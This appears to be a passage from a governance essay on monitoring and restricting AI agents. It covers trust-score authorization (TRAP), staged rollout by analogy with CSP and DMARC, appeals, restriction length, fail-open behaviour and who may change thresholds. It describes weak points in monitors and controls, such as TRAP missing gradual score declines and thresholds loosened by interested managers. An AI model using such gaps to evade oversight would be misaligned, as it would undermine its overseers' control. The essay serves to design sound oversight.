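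In a test with 1,936 events, the system intervened in 94.8% of the 842 events that broke a policy, while a simpler system based on user roles and lists of allowed tools intervened in 67.1%. The stricter system also interfered with more acceptable events (4.2% compared with 2.1%), and agents completed fewer of their tasks under it (86.9% compared with 90.7%). Many of its interventions were mild. Of the 798 correct ones, 619 were refusals, 121 were requests for human approval, and 58 made the agent save some usable work before its budget ran out.

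Violations made up 43% of the test events. If they made up 1% and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one intervention in five would be correct. A fixed rule can still trigger the wrong response if someone enters the wrong facts, so mild responses remain useful even without a risk score.

Tripathi and colleagues separate errors in the facts from errors in the decision:

P(violation allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(violation allowed, given correct facts)

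Their proofs cover only the second term. They say the 44 violations that got through came from the first term, because of problems such as mislabelled documents and incomplete tool descriptions. The purchasing company may therefore prevent more bad payments by correcting the supplier register than by refining the rule that relies on it.

### Lowering authority and raising it again

If the company uses one threshold in both directions, an agent whose score hovers around it will keep losing and regaining its authority. Many designs therefore restrict quickly and restore slowly. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule of this kind, which they call TRAP. It calculates a score from three measures, each between 0 and 1:

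score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new score. To rise one level, it needs three scores in a row at least 0.05 above the top of its current level. Otherwise, its authority stays the same.

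An agent at level 3 with a score of 0.60 drops immediately to level 1 if its score falls to 0.30 in one interval. If the score instead falls by 0.03 in each of ten intervals, it also ends at 0.30, but the agent stays at level 3 because no single fall exceeds 0.10.

Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that waits for three readings before either restricting the agent or restoring its authority. They ran both on 100 simulated histories in which conditions got worse at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. After an abrupt decline, TRAP restricted the agent at once, while the symmetric rule took two intervals. The table shows the average number of intervals, out of the 20 before recovery began, in which the agent had more authority than its score supported.

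| How conditions got worse | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

TRAP performed very well after a sudden decline, but worse than the symmetric rule after a gradual one. Its figure was slightly better for the slowest decline, but only because the score took longer to fall below the agent's level.

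The simulation used artificial data and no real agent, and the researchers added the gradual declines after seeing the main results, so the exact figures may not apply to a company's system. But the weakness comes from TRAP's rule, which lowers authority only after a sharp fall in the score, however low the score gets.

TRAP also gave agents their first increase in authority sooner after the abrupt decline, in 10.7 intervals instead of 17.1. This is limited evidence in TRAP's favour, because both rules use the same test for an increase. The difference must come from the agents' starting levels. TRAP had pushed them lower, to where the next boundary was closer.

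A trigger needs to test the level of a score as well as changes in it. The purchasing company could lower the agent's payment limit immediately after a sharp fall in the agent's score, and also whenever the score has been too low for the current limit for two days. AgentCap already tests the level before each payment. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a level test to TRAP but have not tried it. With a three-reading wait like the symmetric rule's, this test would probably still leave authority too high for about half of a gradual decline. A shorter wait would help but would cause more wrongful restrictions.

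### Introducing the rule in stages

The company can start relying on its estimates gradually. It can first run the monitor without consequences, then let a person decide on each alarm, and automate the response only if the first two stages go well.

Web developers have worked like this for years. A Content Security Policy lets them control what a page may load or run (W3C, *Content Security Policy Level 3*, 2021). A new policy can easily block something the page needs. Browsers therefore have a report-only mode, which reports what the policy would have blocked but still loads it (http.dev, *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only*). The mode has no effect unless the developer specifies where to send the reports (MDN, *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*). A company makes much the same mistake if it logs alarms for six months without assigning anyone to read them.

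Email has a more elaborate link from evidence to enforcement. Fraudsters often send false invoices that appear to come from a real supplier's address. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current form of a standard that lets the owner of an internet domain publish a policy for messages that fail an authenticity check. The owner can express no preference ("none"), mark the messages as suspicious ("quarantine") or ask receivers to refuse them ("reject").

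Owners usually start with "none", under which receivers must handle mail as before but can send the owner reports. From these, owners often learn that a forgotten server or an outside contractor is sending genuine mail without the right credentials. They must fix such problems before asking for stricter treatment. Domains whose users might write to mailing lists should generally avoid "reject". Owners who want it anyway should first spend at least a month on "none", then as long on "quarantine". An owner can also set a test flag, which announces a policy but asks receivers to apply the next milder one.

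Even then, the standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) forbids receivers to refuse a message solely because of a "reject" policy. They must consider other evidence, such as the sender's usual pattern, and if they have none, they must treat the message as suspicious rather than refuse it. This is because genuine mail can fail the check when a mailing list forwards it. If a receiver refuses such a message, the list's software may treat the subscriber's address as invalid and automatically cancel the subscription, even though the subscriber did not send the message.

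Receivers have mostly ignored this advice, as Herr and Levine admit. They often refuse mail from lists, and list operators have spent a decade altering senders' addresses to get around this. So it is not enough for the writer of a rule to introduce it carefully if someone else enforces it more strictly than intended.

*State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (Agbedo and Qu, 2026) recommends the same order for AI systems that propose changes to a company's security settings: observation, then human approval of each change, and automation only after tests in the company's own environment. It also advises against applying a change on the basis of a confidence score alone. The software it describes first checks who is requesting the change, what evidence supports it and whether the rules permit it. In 36 scripted scenarios, the software scored 0.97 out of 1 on record-keeping and recovery,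 against 0.72 for a simulated human procedure. However, the scoring rules differed, and the experiment did not test whether staged adoption works better than immediate automation.

For the purchasing agent, a record-only stage of 60 working days should produce about three false alarms, enough for the company to notice if the true rate is far above 5%. There is a 55% chance that no real violation occurs in that time, so the company would have to plant some to learn much about detection. If the monitor catches 40 of 50 planted violations, its true detection rate for violations like those is probably between 67% and 89%.

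In the approval stage, a clerk decides whether each alarm should lead to a pause. This advisory design lets the company measure the losses a pause causes. The company should write down the conditions for automation before this stage begins, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. If they are met, it can automate the one-day pause and leave withdrawal to people. It should keep planting violations, in case people learn to evade the monitor.

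### Notice, correction and appeal

Restricting the agent affects people, even though the agent has no rights. Its manager has to explain late payments, and suppliers wait for their money. The company should tell the manager and suppliers which batch caused the restriction, what the agent may no longer do and how to contest the decision. The notice also has to reach them in time, unlike many of Michigan's questionnaires.

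If a clerk finds that an alarm was false, the company should mark the entry as false rather than delete it, because deleting it would hide the monitor's mistake. The company should then recalculate everything that depended on the alarm, including any refusals it caused.

A successful appeal should restore the agent's previous level, because an agent demoted by a faulty reading cannot always earn that level back. Under TRAP's settings, an agent with a steady score of 0.54 can stay at level 3 indefinitely. If one faulty reading of 0.30 drops it to level 1, it climbs to level 2 once its readings return to 0.54, but it never reaches level 3, which requires three scores of at least 0.55.

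The person who hears the appeal should neither run the monitor nor be responsible for how many invoices the agent pays. For a one-day pause, a phone call to that person may be enough. Before a withdrawal, the manager should have a full chance to respond, and the company can keep risky payments on hold meanwhile. If the appeal reveals a fault in the rule, the company can correct it and add the case to the tests for every later version, as Tripathi and colleagues propose.

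### How long should a restriction last?

The cost of a pause grows each day, while the evidence behind it stays the same. One alarm, at odds of 16 to 99, supports a response that costs at most

(16/99) × 50,000 ≈ 8,100

if it turns out to be wrong. At 2,000 a day, that is four days. If nobody has confirmed the alarm by then, the company should lift the pause. A ten-day pause would need a probability of 29%, twice what one alarm provides.

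A restriction can expire on a set date when the potential harm is modest. If a missed violation could cost 5 million, the same alarm would justify a pause of about 400 days. If a system could cause a disaster, the restriction should stay in place until somebody has investigated the system and cleared it.

Permissions should also expire, because the evidence behind them goes out of date. In the system Tripathi and colleagues describe, changing an approved service's security settings sends the service back for review. The purchasing company could likewise require a new review each time the model changes.

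### When the monitor or the control breaks

A system *fails open* if it lets activity continue when a check breaks, and *fails closed* if it stops the activity. Under DMARC, if a lookup error interrupts the check, the message has neither passed nor failed. Herr and Levine let the receiver choose whether to deliver the message or refuse it temporarily and invite the sender to try again.

The purchasing company can use the cost rule to help decide whether to hold a batch during an outage. With no working monitor, the probability of a violation is the base rate of 1%, which is below the 4% needed for a pause, so the company should let the batch go if the outage is brief and ordinary. But if somebody may have caused the outage to hide a payment, the probability could easily exceed 4%, and the company should hold the batch.

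The control can also fail. In one of Agbedo and Qu's scenarios, the software tried to restore the earlier settings after a failed change, but a slow connection stretched this to 120 seconds, twice the permitted time. In another, the software correctly blocked a request from an unidentified user but kept no record of it, so an investigator would have found no trace of the attempt. The company should therefore log refusals as well as payments, and confirm that a new limit has taken effect. A final check just before the bank accepts the money would catch payments the agent had prepared under the old limit.

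### Who may change a threshold?

The cost estimates need as much protection as the threshold. If the agent's manager cuts the estimated cost of a missed violation from 50,000 to 10,000, the threshold for a pause rises from 4% to 17%, and a single alarm no longer triggers one. A manager whose performance depends on paying invoices quickly has an obvious reason to make this change, much as Silicon Valley Bank had a reason to change the assumptions in its stress test.

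The company should give the decision to somebody without that interest, such as its audit committee. Changes should apply only to later batches and come with a written reason. In an emergency, any employee on duty could tighten the rule for a few days, but loosening it should require the committee's approval.

People also need some freedom to depart from the rule in unusual cases. DMARC takes a sensible approach, under which receivers who do not follow a domain owner's policy should report this and explain why. If the purchasing company's clerks cancel most pauses for the same reason, the committee has good evidence that the rule needs changing.

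The costs of a wrongful restriction and of a missed violation should both include losses to outsiders, such as a small supplier that cannot pay its staff because of a wrongful pause. For a frontier model, the larger omission is likely to be harm to the public from a missed violation. A developer that counts all of its own lost sales but only part of that harm will set the threshold for restricting its model too high. A regulator therefore has good reason to set the cost of a missed violation, or at least a minimum for it.

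### A checklist

| Question about the measure | Keep it assurance-only if | Make it advisory if | Make it binding if |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well does anyone know its error rates? | Nobody has tested it yet | Tests give a rough idea | Tests with planted violations support the chosen response |
| Who controls the record? | The party it describes | That party, but outsiders can check it | Somebody with no stake in the result |
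| How close is it to the harm? | Only loosely related | Related, but the context matters | It records the harm or a reliable warning of it |
| Can a person decide well? | Nobody needs to decide yet | Yes, with enough time and independence | No, because the decision is urgent or the person has reasons to delay |
| Would consequences make people hide problems? | Yes, and no other source exists | Possibly | No, because an independent source would reveal them |
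| What would a wrongful response do? | Cause harm that the evidence cannot justify | Cause harm that varies from case to case | Cause limited harm that an appeal can reverse |

A measure should meet all the conditions in the last column before a rule acts on it without human judgement. Whether it meets them depends on the response as well as the measure. One alarm about a batch can automatically trigger a short pause. For a decision to withdraw the agent, even three alarms should remain advisory, at least until the company knows how often its monitors are wrong at the same time. A developer's own count of its incidents belongs in the assurance-only column.

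The company should revisit the table once a measure is in use. If readers follow a published score almost every time, as with SCHUFA's credit scores, the score needs the same notice, appeal and end date as a formal rule.
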